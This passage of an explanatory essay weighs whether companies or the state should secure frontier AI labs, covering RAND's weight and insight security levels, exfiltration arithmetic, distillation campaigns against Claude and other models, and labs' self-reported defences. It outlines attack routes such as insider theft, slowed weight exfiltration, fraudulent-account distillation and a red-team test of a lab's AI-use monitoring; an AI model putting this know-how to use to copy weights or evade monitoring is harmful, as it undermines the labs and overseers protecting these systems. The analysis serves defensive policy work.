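| The state secures private labs | Supplies intelligence, vetting, testing and perhaps guards, while companies run the research | States are the main attackers, and companies can't obtain everything they need to stop them |
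| The state runs the project | Directs the research itself, probably after merging the labs | State control protects secrets better than state help to private labs would, by enough to justify the delay, the reaction abroad and the concentration of power |

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist who has written books on the harms of government secrecy, combines the first two conclusions in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025). He would leave low-risk models unregulated and require developers of intermediate models to disclose their safety tests and keep weights and new algorithms secret. For the riskiest models, he wants government-audited data centres, cleared staff and a classification system that treats the models as state secrets. He thinks a full "Manhattan Project-like program" may be unnecessary.

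Much of Arnold's evidence comes from Harris and Harris. He also calls the labs "the security equivalent of swiss cheese", a phrase the investor Marc Andreessen had used in a passage that Aschenbrenner quoted. Andreessen went on to say he assumed that China had fully penetrated the American labs. Several alarming documents may therefore rest on fewer independent sources than they appear to.

The witnesses at the July hearing called for more counter-intelligence protection for private labs. Harris and Harris plan for a national project but leave its exact form open, and many of their recommendations would work without one. For example, they want the government to give labs regular intelligence about threats and the NSA to test the labs' defences.

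Aschenbrenner takes the argument furthest in *IV. The Project*, another essay in his series. He predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will be in charge of building superintelligence. The leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He argues that security alone makes this necessary. But the measures he lists are strict vetting, constant monitoring, work in rooms designed to prevent eavesdropping, and guarded data centres, all of which a government could provide to a private lab. He compares the arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, which are private companies.

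His case for putting the state in charge rests more on power and safety than on secrecy. He doesn't want a chief executive to control something comparable to a nuclear arsenal, and he points out that the labs' special governance arrangements collapsed the first time they were tested. He also doubts that competing companies would delay a dangerous model during a crisis. These are serious reasons, but someone could accept all of them and still believe that companies keep secrets well.

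### Could companies buy the same security?

Companies can buy much of what the state offers. Aschenbrenner himself points out that trading firms such as Jane Street keep their secrets, even though their staff could destroy the firm's advantage in an hour's conversation with a competitor. He thinks private companies could probably resist ordinary economic espionage. Companies can also hire experts in attacking buildings. The people who found the weakness during the data-centre visit were former special forces operators.

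The state can also imprison people who steal secrets from labs it doesn't run. A court convicted the former Google engineer of economic espionage even though Google was an ordinary company. He had copied confidential code into a note-taking application and exported it as PDF files. Better monitoring by Google might have stopped him without classified intelligence.

Supporters of state security reply that trading firms don't face a foreign intelligence service's full effort. An unnamed security expert told Aschenbrenner that even after an all-out private security effort, China could probably steal the model weights if it made this its top priority, and that only something like a government project could cut the chance below 10%. This is one person's estimate, but others have said similar things. A former military security specialist told Harris and Harris that he wouldn't consider AI chips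 safe from states unless the NSA or CIA had helped to design them. Companies can hire former intelligence officers for what they remember, but those officers can't provide current intelligence or the legal power to investigate a suspect.

The objection is therefore strong for ordinary theft but weak for theft by a determined state. Even in that case, the reply mostly supports government help for private labs, since a company can receive intelligence briefings and let the NSA look for security flaws in its systems without handing over its research.

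### Would a national project speed up the race?

Treating AI as a weapon may also encourage rivals to do the same. Harris and Harris accept much of this objection. The people they interviewed agreed that a superintelligence project would use too much energy to hide, so China would know about it from the start, speed up its own work and try to disrupt the American effort. Harris and Harris recommend that the United States actively delay China's progress, though they admit this risks escalation.

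They answer that China is already racing. They cite its announcement of a trillion-yuan investment in AI infrastructure, which they value at about $275 billion after adjusting for Chinese prices. That announcement came within days of the one for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, but the timing is weak evidence either way, since no government plans so large an investment in a few days. They add that foreign states would have reason to sabotage private labs too.

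Aschenbrenner's own account strengthens the objection. In 2024 he thought the labs still had time to improve their security because China's leaders had probably not yet grasped the importance of AGI. A public American project to build superintelligence would be likely to convince them of it. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, merging teams makes a race safer, but greater enmity between the remaining teams can cancel the gain.

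*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, an online critique by an employee of an AI startup, challenges the comparison with the atomic bomb by asking which hard step in AI the United States could stop China from reproducing. Aschenbrenner's best historical example is a measurement from 1940, when the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite could help sustain a nuclear chain reaction. German scientists measured graphite wrongly, had no published result to correct them, and turned to heavy water instead. A fellow physicist, Leo Szilard, had persuaded Fermi not to publish, a year before the American government began its full-scale bomb project. The episode shows that secrecy can matter enormously, but not that the state has to run the research.

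AI research may hold secrets of similar value. Lab researchers told Harris and Harris that one insight, explained in ten minutes, could make training ten times more efficient. Harris and Harris cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which improved its efficiency more than tenfold with three simple techniques. But DeepSeek published those techniques. Its success shows that such insights are valuable and that Chinese researchers can find them without stealing anything.

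The urgency of a project also depends on how soon AGI arrives. Kannegieter (2024) criticised Aschenbrenner for basing his claim that AGI was imminent on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Aschenbrenner concedes that regulation might be appropriate if AI develops more slowly than he expects.

### One project or several?

A single Western project would have some security advantages. It could impose one set of rules and remove the competition that tempts American labs to skimp on security. It could also build new data centres with security designed in, which matters because several specialists told Harris and Harris that the strongest protection probably can't be added to existing ones. Aschenbrenner thinks that only a few dozen people at a lab need the key details of any one breakthrough, and that the government could vet and monitor them closely.

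Merging the labs would also remove a crude form of compartmentalisation. A spy at OpenAI today doesn't automatically learn what Anthropic knows, but a spy in a merged project might reach the work of both unless its managers divided it carefully. A single project would also be a more attractive target. Intelligence specialists told Harris and Harris that links between distant sites would be too vulnerable, which favours building the project in a single region. As with a single company, concentration then helps only if the project defends itself better than the separate labs do, and no one has published a measurement of how much better it would do.

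The transition could take years. One security expert estimated in early 2025 that the labs would need at least 18 months to two years, and massive investment, to withstand most ordinary operations by leading states. Moving and clearing researchers would also take time. A senior researcher at one lab told Harris and Harris that well over half of its researchers were born abroad and a fairly high proportion of the staff were Chinese nationals. Strict vetting might exclude some of the people who best understand the models.

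Harris and Harris call for a better vetting process than the ordinary security clearance, after officials told them that Top Secret clearances take too long and ignore useful information. An expert on background checks said that investigators may miss a criminal record in one county because the person has moved across the country. Admitting that government vetting falls short is a considerable concession from people who want the state to do more, because the argument that a state would protect secrets better depends heavily on how well it vets staff.

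There are also doubts about the government's competence. Aschenbrenner recalls that the first American committee on uranium gave Fermi only $6,000 and that the government ignored a crucial British report for months. He isn't confident that a government AI project would manage the dangers well, but he prefers one because he thinks the alternative is worse. In December 2024, Department of Energy officials told Harris and Harris that nobody could assemble more than one gigawatt of power in one place within the next couple of years. Engineers installing gas turbines thought three to five gigawatts was possible. Harris and Harris suspect the officials had considered only low-carbon energy.

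Supervising such a project would be difficult because overseers would need to know its secrets, and each one would be another person a foreign service could try to recruit. During the Second World War only a few members of Congress knew about the Manhattan Project, and officials did not brief Harry Truman on it while he was vice president. Aschenbrenner wants Congress involved this time and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. Harris and Harris want several leaders to approve major decisions and overseers to talk directly to researchers.

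Aschenbrenner trusts the state with this power because courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained it for centuries. He also warns that a chief executive with superintelligent AI could seize power without employees' help, because machines would be doing most of their work. But an official in charge of the same AI would need fewer generals, so their refusal would be a weaker restraint.

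## What has to be protected and how protection is measured

Whether a company or a state would guard a frontier lab better depends partly on what needs protecting. A rival would want to copy the weights of the lab's models, the algorithmic insights behind them, and the models' behaviour, meaning how they reason and answer. The weights are one large file. The insights are small and sit in people's heads, code and chat messages. Every customer can observe the behaviour. These assets are exposed in different ways, so a measure that protects one may do nothing to protect the others.

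### What a limit on outgoing data can and cannot stop

A model with about one trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, fills about one terabyte at one byte per parameter. A thief who has broken into the lab's network and can send data out at 100 megabits per second needs about 22 hours to copy the file. If the lab limits outgoing data from the machines that hold the weights to one gigabyte a day, the same theft takes 1,000 days. By then the model would be worth much less, since open-weight models have been catching up with closed ones in under a year.

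The limit has gaps. The thief could finish in about 16 months by rounding each number to fit into half a byte, with some loss of quality. Someone who can reach the machines in person can carry away a terabyte on a pocket-sized drive. A lab also can't apply so tight a limit to the machines that answer its customers, because a popular service sends out more than a gigabyte of plain text, or roughly 170 million words, in a day.

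The limit is useless against the theft of an idea. A 200-character sentence takes up one five-millionth of the daily allowance, and an employee could also pass the idea on in conversation.

### Five classes of attacker and five levels of security

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, focuses on a model's weights, a large file of numbers, because they combine everything expensive about the model, including the computing power, data and research. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. Apart from computers, a thief who has the weights needs only to know the model's architecture, its basic design, and might work that out from the weights. RAND also thought the weights easier to protect than the rest, because the file is bulky and most staff can do their jobs by using the model without reading the raw numbers.

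RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or techniques for getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. Many are ordinary, such as guessing passwords or attacking outdated software. Others include bribing staff, getting a spy hired, compromising a supplier, picking up signals that leak from equipment, and sending in soldiers. RAND found evidence that attackers had already used most of the 38 successfully. It included the rest because experts thought they were likely to be used soon, or because several experts vouched for cases that they could not make public.

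RAND then sorted attackers by the resources behind a single operation and defined a security level for each class. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), restated the definitions.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources behind one operation | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Login with a second proof of identity; access only to what a job requires; basic training |
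| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; guarded data centres; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them; approval by more than one person; a programme for detecting insiders |
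| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence services | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state powers | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware; chips that protect the weights even during use; vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus access built up over decades | Weights on a completely isolated network; supervision of everyone who enters; protection equivalent to that for Top Secret material |

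Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND also asks for independent layers of defence, starting with two at SL3 and rising to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The number grows quickly because intelligence services hold stocks of zero-days, software flaws that the makers don't yet know about, so a defender has to assume that some layers will fail without warning. At SL4 the lab stops relying on software at the most critical points and enforces the rules in hardware.

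SL3 is the first level meant to stop insiders. RAND left them out of SL2, while warning that they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level. The typical insider at SL3 is a disgruntled employee with good access but modest means. An employee who steals with a foreign intelligence service's money, equipment and advice is closer to the attackers that SL4 and SL5 should stop. OpenAI and Anthropic were rated at or just below level 3 in December, which would leave both short of the levels meant to stop states.

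RAND worded the top level more cautiously than the others. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the attackers it is meant to stop, whereas one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve and expected that labs would need help from the national security community to get there. It did not think anyone could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state with off-the-shelf products and standard industry methods. This supports the premise that companies can't stop the most serious attackers alone, but it doesn't show that the state has to run the labs, since RAND wrote all five levels for AI companies to carry out.

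### How RAND derived the levels

The levels are based on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security, and six were government specialists in information security. The rest were security experts from industry, independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats.

The experts scored how feasible each technique was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), assuming the target was an average technology company with basic protections. Most scored only some of the techniques, and some gave ranges or comments, so RAND's final scores are a rough consensus, not an average. RAND then assigned each defence to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the technique in question. For example, if a technique scores 1 for amateurs, opportunists and criminals but 3 for intelligence services, the defence against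 it belongs in SL4. Eight of the 38 techniques were out of reach for the three weaker classes but feasible for states. A company whose security team has only dealt with criminals may not have planned for any of these eight.

RAND then revised the lists of measures in several rounds with the experts. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, quibbled over the details of SL3, and disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some believed that the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, and others that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. A lab at SL3 needs no help from a government if the first group is right, but even a government project couldn't keep the weights safe from such an operation if the second is.

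They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought a lab could never secure its weights without cutting the number to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary, impractical or not worthwhile. They debated limits on outgoing data heatedly. Supporters called the limits extremely useful and said they would barely affect legitimate work, while opponents called them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

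The public record can't settle these disputes. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. As a result, nobody outside the intelligence services knows of enough past attacks to check whether the SL4 measures stop the attackers they are meant to stop. RAND said its lists were not a complete standard or a compliance regime, and expected to have to correct them. A lab that claims SL3 is saying that its defences match what a group of experts considered sufficient in 2024. That is useful for comparing labs and finding gaps, but it is weaker evidence than a test result.

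### What a level does not promise

Even a lab that meets a security level may lose its weights to the attackers it prepared for. SL4 should stop "most" standard state operations, and RAND estimated that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 of those a year. If a lab's defences defeat 95% of such operations and the attempts are independent, an attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts. The 95% is invented, but the same reasoning applies to any figure below 100%. Detecting failed attempts is therefore valuable, because a lab that notices the third attempt can change its defences before the fourteenth.

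A high security level in most areas doesn't make up for a low one elsewhere. RAND stressed that better protection against hacking does nothing against a burglar or a bribed employee, and that a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure machine makes the other protections useless. An average across categories would therefore overstate a lab's security, because an attacker chooses the weakest category.

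RAND's levels concern theft, so they don't measure whether someone could sabotage a model or misuse it through an ordinary account. They also mostly assume a foreign attacker, though RAND noted that a lab would find its weights much harder to protect in a country whose own intelligence service uses state power against organisations on its soil. This omission is awkward for proposals that a government should guard the labs, because that government would already have access to them.

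### Why algorithmic insights are harder to protect

RAND deliberately set algorithmic insights, the know-how behind a model, aside in 2024. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues returned to them two years later.

Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. Someone who stole a full year of this progress would gain roughly as much as by tripling their computing power. A stolen method can also improve every model the thief trains afterwards, whereas stolen weights provide only one finished model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a developer trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival who had learned of it before publication could have made each of its own models more useful.

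Stealing a training method helps only a thief who has the chips, data and engineers to apply it. The method loses value once others discover it, and some insights give an advantage for only a few weeks. Stolen model weights are useful to a much wider range of thieves, including a terrorist group that could never train a model.

Insights are harder to protect, partly because they lack what the researchers call a natural "size defense". A lab can slow the theft of a terabyte, but some of the most important ideas in AI are short enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The researchers found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. The same training recipe may exist as code on several laptops, as a document, as slides for executives and in the memories of the people who wrote it. More staff also need to know it, because engineers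 can't apply a method that nobody has explained to them. Outsiders can sometimes infer an insight from what a model does, without any contact with the lab.

The list of attack vectors grew from 38 to 44. The six additions include drawing information out of employees in conversation, learning it from former employees, and looking over someone's shoulder on a train. Experts thought even amateurs could carry out several of the techniques, such as using passwords that staff had left exposed. Such attacks succeed because defenders are careless, so classified intelligence about foreign services would do little to prevent them. Internal AI tools are a newer risk, since a coding assistant with access to all of a lab's code could reveal one team's secrets to another.

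The researchers' main remedy is compartmentalisation, the method that intelligence agencies use. They defined five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which match the same five classes of attacker and add to the measures for weights:

- ISL1 adds little to the ordinary protections for weights.
- ISL2 asks teams to share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it.
- ISL3 turns this habit into formal compartments with lists of authorised people, and bans personal devices from AI research.
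- ISL4 uses encryption to separate the compartments. Employees have to report certain relationships, accept strict rules on foreign travel and work remotely only from approved places.
- ISL5 requires government-style clearance or something equivalent, bans remote work on the protected insights and includes living quarters on site.

Suppose a lab divides its secrets equally among ten compartments. A spy in one of them learns a tenth of what a spy in an open lab could learn. But if the next breakthrough depends on combining work from three compartments, somebody needs access to all three, and that person becomes the most valuable one to recruit. ISL5 bars everyone from working across the most sensitive compartments, which removes that target but probably also prevents some breakthroughs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that this is particularly hard in AI research, where people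 often combine ideas from different fields.

The evidence for these levels is thinner than the evidence for the weight levels. It comes from a workshop with 20 experts in May 2025, ten of whom took part only in writing, along with eight interviews and a literature search. RAND counted one specialist in AI research among the 20, so the panel knew far more about stopping spies than about how the restrictions would affect research. Former intelligence officials mostly considered shielded and soundproofed rooms essential against states, whereas some cybersecurity specialists doubted that they were worth the money. Few participants disputed that strong security was needed or that it was expensive, but they disagreed about whether a given lab's secrets justified the cost.

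A lab can protect its weights and its insights at different security levels. The researchers describe a company that might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. A single security rating for a lab can therefore hide a serious weakness, and an insight may be what a rival state wants most. A lab is less likely to protect its insights better than its weights, because it has to protect its models to protect the ideas in them.

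### How rivals copy a model's behaviour

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, doesn't require a break-in. Labs distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. It becomes a security problem when someone secretly distills a competitor's model on a large scale and the competitor has forbidden it.

On 8 September 2026, three US agencies accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation, according to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*. In a joint advisory (2026), the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend civilian networks, named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said that since at least late 2024 these companies had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) from Claude, GPT,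 Gemini and Grok. They described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", and thought that the Chinese government probably knew.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published the same month, gave figures for the traffic to Claude. Each exchange is a request and the model's reply.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges Anthropic attributed to it |
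|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

The totals cover different periods, so they are not directly comparable. DeepSeek's daily rate was about half of Alibaba's. Alibaba's campaign was still the largest that Anthropic had measured. It mainly sought Claude's reasoning, the steps the model works through before it answers, and Alibaba used the results to train its Qwen models. According to Anthropic, reasoning is valuable because it improves a model at nearly every task, including ones that hardly appear in the copied exchanges.

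A company can distil a model without writing the questions itself. Anthropic reported that Moonshot AI and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and saved the replies as training material. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, which a company can do without opening an account with the model's developer.

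The accusers made these attributions themselves, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in making rivals look like copyists. The agencies and the company name several of the same firms, which makes the general claim more credible, though the two accounts may not be independent because Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities. The details deserve more caution. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The exchange counts also measure traffic, not how much the copies gained from it.

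Supporters of strict secrecy had cited DeepSeek as proof that a few clever methods can replace a great deal of computing power. DeepSeek had said that its widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million covered only the final training run, not its earlier research. The NSA, CISA and FBI call the figure misleading because it also leaves out the cost of the data that the company obtained through distillation. Some of the gain credited to clever methods may therefore have come from American models' answers.

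A distilled model imitates the original but lacks its safeguards and can fall well short of its abilities. Anthropic said that Z.ai had targeted the hacking abilities of American models before it released the open-weight model GLM-5.3. Epoch AI later found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox's published security fixes into working attacks. If Anthropic is right, abilities that an American lab had put behind safeguards helped improve a model that anyone can download.

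### Why neither a vault nor vetted staff stops distillation

Even if a lab has reached SL5, with its weights on an isolated network behind eight layers of defence and a security clearance for every employee, selling access to the model lets a rival open an account, ask questions and train on the answers. The rival doesn't have to steal a file or recruit an employee.

RAND included distillation among its 38 attack vectors, although in 2024 the experts were very unsure how feasible such AI-specific attacks were. One of its SL3 measures limits the number of requests from a single login. By itself, that does little against a campaign like Alibaba's, which peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 860 per account. A programmer who lets an AI agent work all day could plausibly generate as many.

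The kind of vetting that would help is customer vetting. Anthropic looks for networks of related accounts, blocks requests that appear designed to extract its models' abilities, and can demand proof of identity. Claude also now summarises its reasoning, which makes copied transcripts less useful for training other models. The results have been mixed. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. But Z.ai gave up trying to copy Claude Fable 5's hacking abilities after the model's safeguards spoiled its attempts. Its researchers switched to an older Claude model and to another American lab's best model, whose safeguards they thought were weaker.

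The agencies recommended that labs quietly worsen their answers to suspected distillers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) listed options such as limiting how deeply a model reasons or sending suspects to a weaker model without telling them. However, an honest customer whom the lab wrongly suspects will also get worse answers and won't know why.

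Governments can help here, though not with clearances or armed guards. The companies that distil spread their requests across several labs, cloud providers and resellers, so no single lab sees a whole campaign. The agencies therefore want the labs and the other providers to compare what they know. Intelligence about who is behind a reseller would also help. Official pressure is unlikely to deter anyone. In the newsletter *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, which Lawfare republished, Uren (2026) doubted in May 2026 that an earlier US government plan would frighten Chinese labs. Most of the traffic that Anthropic counted came from May to July.

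Anthropic reported no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public. Withholding a model is the most reliable defence against this kind of copying, and a company can do it without help from the state, though it still has to know who it has given access to.

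## How secure frontier labs are by outside assessment and their own account

Withholding a model from customers stops rivals from distilling it, but the weights remain on the lab's servers, where they could be stolen. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had a model called Model 2 that only its staff could use. The newsletter writer thezvi (2026) described it in *Anthropic Risk Report* as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anyone who stole its weights would have had a better model than any Anthropic sold.

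### The December 2026 rating

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, but the assessments behind that report are not public, and neither Daily Sabah nor ProtoThema names the assessors. Outsiders can't tell when the assessors did their work, or whether they tried to break in or only compared each company's measures with RAND's list. They also can't tell which company was below SL3, or in what respect. A lab could miss SL3 because of one badly configured server or because any engineer can copy the weights, and it would get the same rating either way.

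Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security practices, made a similar judgement on the record. She told the newspaper that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Free Press Journal (2026), and that this is well below what a company needs to defend itself against a state as capable as China. Her statement makes the rating more credible, though she may have relied on the same assessments.

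Anne Neuberger, who led intelligence operations at the NSA and later became deputy national security adviser, said that the labs could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to". If she is right, part of the gap comes from the companies' own choices, which supports the premise that competing labs underinvest in security. She favors a legal minimum for security, which would leave the research in private hands.

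In the replies that ProtoThema reported, neither company disputed the rating. OpenAI said model security was among its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Anthropic said countering advanced state attackers would take more investment. According to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, an Israeli news report, an Anthropic spokesperson also said the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and tightened restrictions on the computers it uses for development. These steps take money and time, so they are better evidence of effort than a statement of priorities, but the company is the only source for them.

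### What Anthropic claims about its own defences

Anthropic's own account is close to the outside rating. In an appendix to its August 2026 risk report, summarised by rud.is, the company describes the protections for its model weights, which it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3, a step on its own scale). These should stop cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. They are not designed to stop sophisticated insiders, or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws in one attack. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop these attackers.

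Whether this amounts to RAND's SL3 depends largely on what Anthropic means by "sophisticated". The company meets the level's requirement on insiders if its defences fail only against employees whom an intelligence service has trained and equipped, but not if a skilled engineer acting alone could steal the weights. The wording on states is also unclear, because an intelligence service that uses stolen passwords and known flaws is neither on the list of attackers the company expects to stop nor clearly among those it excludes.

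The February edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), helps explain why the company chose this scope. Anthropic uses ASL-3 protections mainly to keep individuals and small groups with limited resources from making chemical or biological weapons. Such people are unlikely to have a stock of unknown software flaws, so defences designed for criminals are reasonable against them. That reasoning doesn't cover a state that wants the model for its armed forces or its own AI industry. In February Anthropic warned that AI able to automate research could upset the balance of power between nations. But the safeguards its summary listed against that danger were monitoring the models' research abilities and checking them for dangerous goals. The summary listed controls against weight theft only under chemical and biological weapons.

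The August appendix names ten controls, most of which are meant to make a stolen login useless. A thief who has an engineer's password still needs a physical security key and an authorised device. The system rejects sensitive operations from unapproved network locations, and users of powerful cloud accounts must log in again every hour. Access to the weights requires a second person's approval. The company also divides its network into segments, lets only approved programs run and restricts where its cloud storage can be. If these controls fail, a limit on outgoing data slows the copying, which gives the central monitoring system time to detect unusual activity.

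Two colleagues working together could defeat the approval rule, and an undiscovered flaw could defeat several controls at once. The list includes neither the chips that protect weights during use, which RAND expects at SL4, nor the completely isolated network it expects at SL5.

Anthropic also blacked out caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six. If the caveats are spread at random and an attacker has to get past three particular controls, the chance that none of the three has a caveat is 4/10 × 3/9 × 2/8, or one in 30. Some caveats may be trivial, and publishing them would help attackers, but readers can't assume that all ten controls work.

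The company expects its position to get harder for three reasons. It is adding computing power from suppliers whose security varies, and it thinks AI models are improving faster than defences. It also expects stealing the weights to become more attractive as stricter customer checks and measures against distillation make it harder to misuse or copy a model through an account. A lab that stops campaigns like those Alibaba and others ran against Claude may therefore give a determined rival more reason to break in.

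All of this is the company's own account. The trust that elects most of Anthropic's board could have asked for an external review of the August report but had not, as thezvi noted. The admissions of weakness are still fairly credible, because a company has little reason to exaggerate them. The claim about other developers is less credible, because Anthropic can't inspect its competitors' defences and the claim makes its own shortfall look normal.

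The report covers events up to 15 July, nearly five months before the Financial Times published its rating. The two accounts match, either because Anthropic's defences had changed little by December or because the assessors had assessed the company in the summer.

Outside testing would be stronger evidence than either account. In February and March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own use of AI. The employee found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. There is no comparable public result for the defences around the model weights.

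### What other labs have promised

Published promises allow a comparison of more companies, but they show what a lab intends to do, not the state of its defences. For the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. None of the 37 indicators is solely about the security of model weights. The closest is the grade for safety frameworks, the documents in which companies explain how they will handle severe risks. The institute also summarised what each framework contains on security.

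| Company | Grade for safety frameworks | Security measures in the institute's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections |
| OpenAI | C+ | Security controls for models with "High" capability; a halt to development at "Critical" |
| Google DeepMind | C | SL2+, SL3 or SL4, depending on what the model can do |
| Meta | C- | Refusals, filters, identity checks and monitoring of users; no security level |
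| xAI | D | Safety training and filters, not tied to its risk thresholds; no security level |
| DeepSeek | F | No framework of its own; signed a Chinese pledge on encryption and access controls |

The summary may leave things out. In December 2025, METR found that eleven of twelve published policies covered security for model weights, so a blank for Meta or xAI in the summary doesn't prove that the company has promised nothing.

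Google DeepMind's promise is the easiest to compare with RAND's scale. The company recommends SL2+, a little above SL2, for models that could give substantial help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation. It recommends SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it. This order makes sense if the worry about weapons is mostly about terrorists and the worry about automated research is mostly about rival states. The panel's experts credited the company with using RAND's levels soundly.

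Google DeepMind follows the goals and principles behind RAND's levels rather than the specific measures RAND lists for each. The company could therefore say it had reached SL3 while an assessor using RAND's list disagreed. For models that could help with biological weapons, Google DeepMind also recommends a slightly lower level than Anthropic appears to aim for. SL3 is the first level on RAND's scale that requires a lab to stop criminal groups.

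OpenAI links security to a model's abilities but doesn't name a RAND level. Its framework lets it adjust its safeguards in response to other developers' releases, as long as it says so publicly, the overall risk of severe harm doesn't rise and its own safeguards remain stronger than theirs. The company's leaders can also overrule the internal committee that reviews the safeguards.

Anthropic thinks developers across the industry should make a strong argument that their models, including any stolen copies, won't make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. But it commits itself only to maintaining or improving its current protections.

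The panel objected that the leading companies have made strict safeguards depend on what competitors do. One reviewer found this in all the developers' policies, and the panel warned of a race to the bottom. There is a case for such policies, since guarding a model that could help terrorists achieves little if they can download an equally dangerous one. The argument is weaker for theft by a state, which may want the best model even when a slightly worse one is free. The policies also mean that one careless developer can give all the others a reason to spend less on safeguards.

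DeepSeek received an F, but it publishes the weights of models such as V4-Pro, so its security matters mainly for its methods and unreleased work. The institute also cautions that Chinese companies may have less reason to publish voluntary promises because they work under binding national rules. A missing document is therefore weaker evidence of poor security at a Chinese lab than at an American one, though this doesn't show that the Chinese lab's secrets are safe.

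### Why the higher levels cost so much

Rosen said that to resist states, the labs would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control over their supply chains and restrict what employees can access. Each change would interfere with how a frontier lab works.

A model on a completely isolated network can't answer customers, so SL5 suits a model that a company keeps to itself, such as Model 2. But Anthropic keeps Model 2 for its value in research. On a test of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to thezvi. A model doing that work needs access to code, data and experiments. Isolating it would mean either moving much of the lab's research inside the isolated network or losing much of the model's research value. Other models raise the same difficulty, since by February Anthropic was already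 using Claude Opus 4.6 in research, model training and security, sometimes with no person directing it.

Most lab staff can work without access to a model's weights, but some of the engineers who run the training need it, and so do interpretability researchers, who study the numbers inside a model to work out why it behaves as it does. If a lab with 5,300 employees gave access to only 50 of them, or fewer than 1%, some of the people shut out would be working on safety.

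The hardware takes the longest. A lab can introduce an approval rule in a week, but for its chips to protect weights during use, a chip designer has to build in that protection, a manufacturer has to produce the chips, and a data-centre owner has to install them. A lab that rents from several suppliers has to persuade each of them, or keep its best models away from those that refuse. A lab that agreed today to pay whatever SL4 costs would probably still wait years for parts of it.

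Anthropic's six-week delay gives some idea of how much security can slow a lab. Six weeks is about 12% of a year, close to the 10% slowdown that Aschenbrenner used in his argument about competing labs. Suppose the company is four months ahead of its pursuers, roughly the average lag of open-weight models in Epoch AI's measurements, and a theft would erase that lead. The delay is then worthwhile only if the extra security lowers the chance of theft by at least 34 percentage points. If the same measures protect three generations of models, 11 points per generation is enough.

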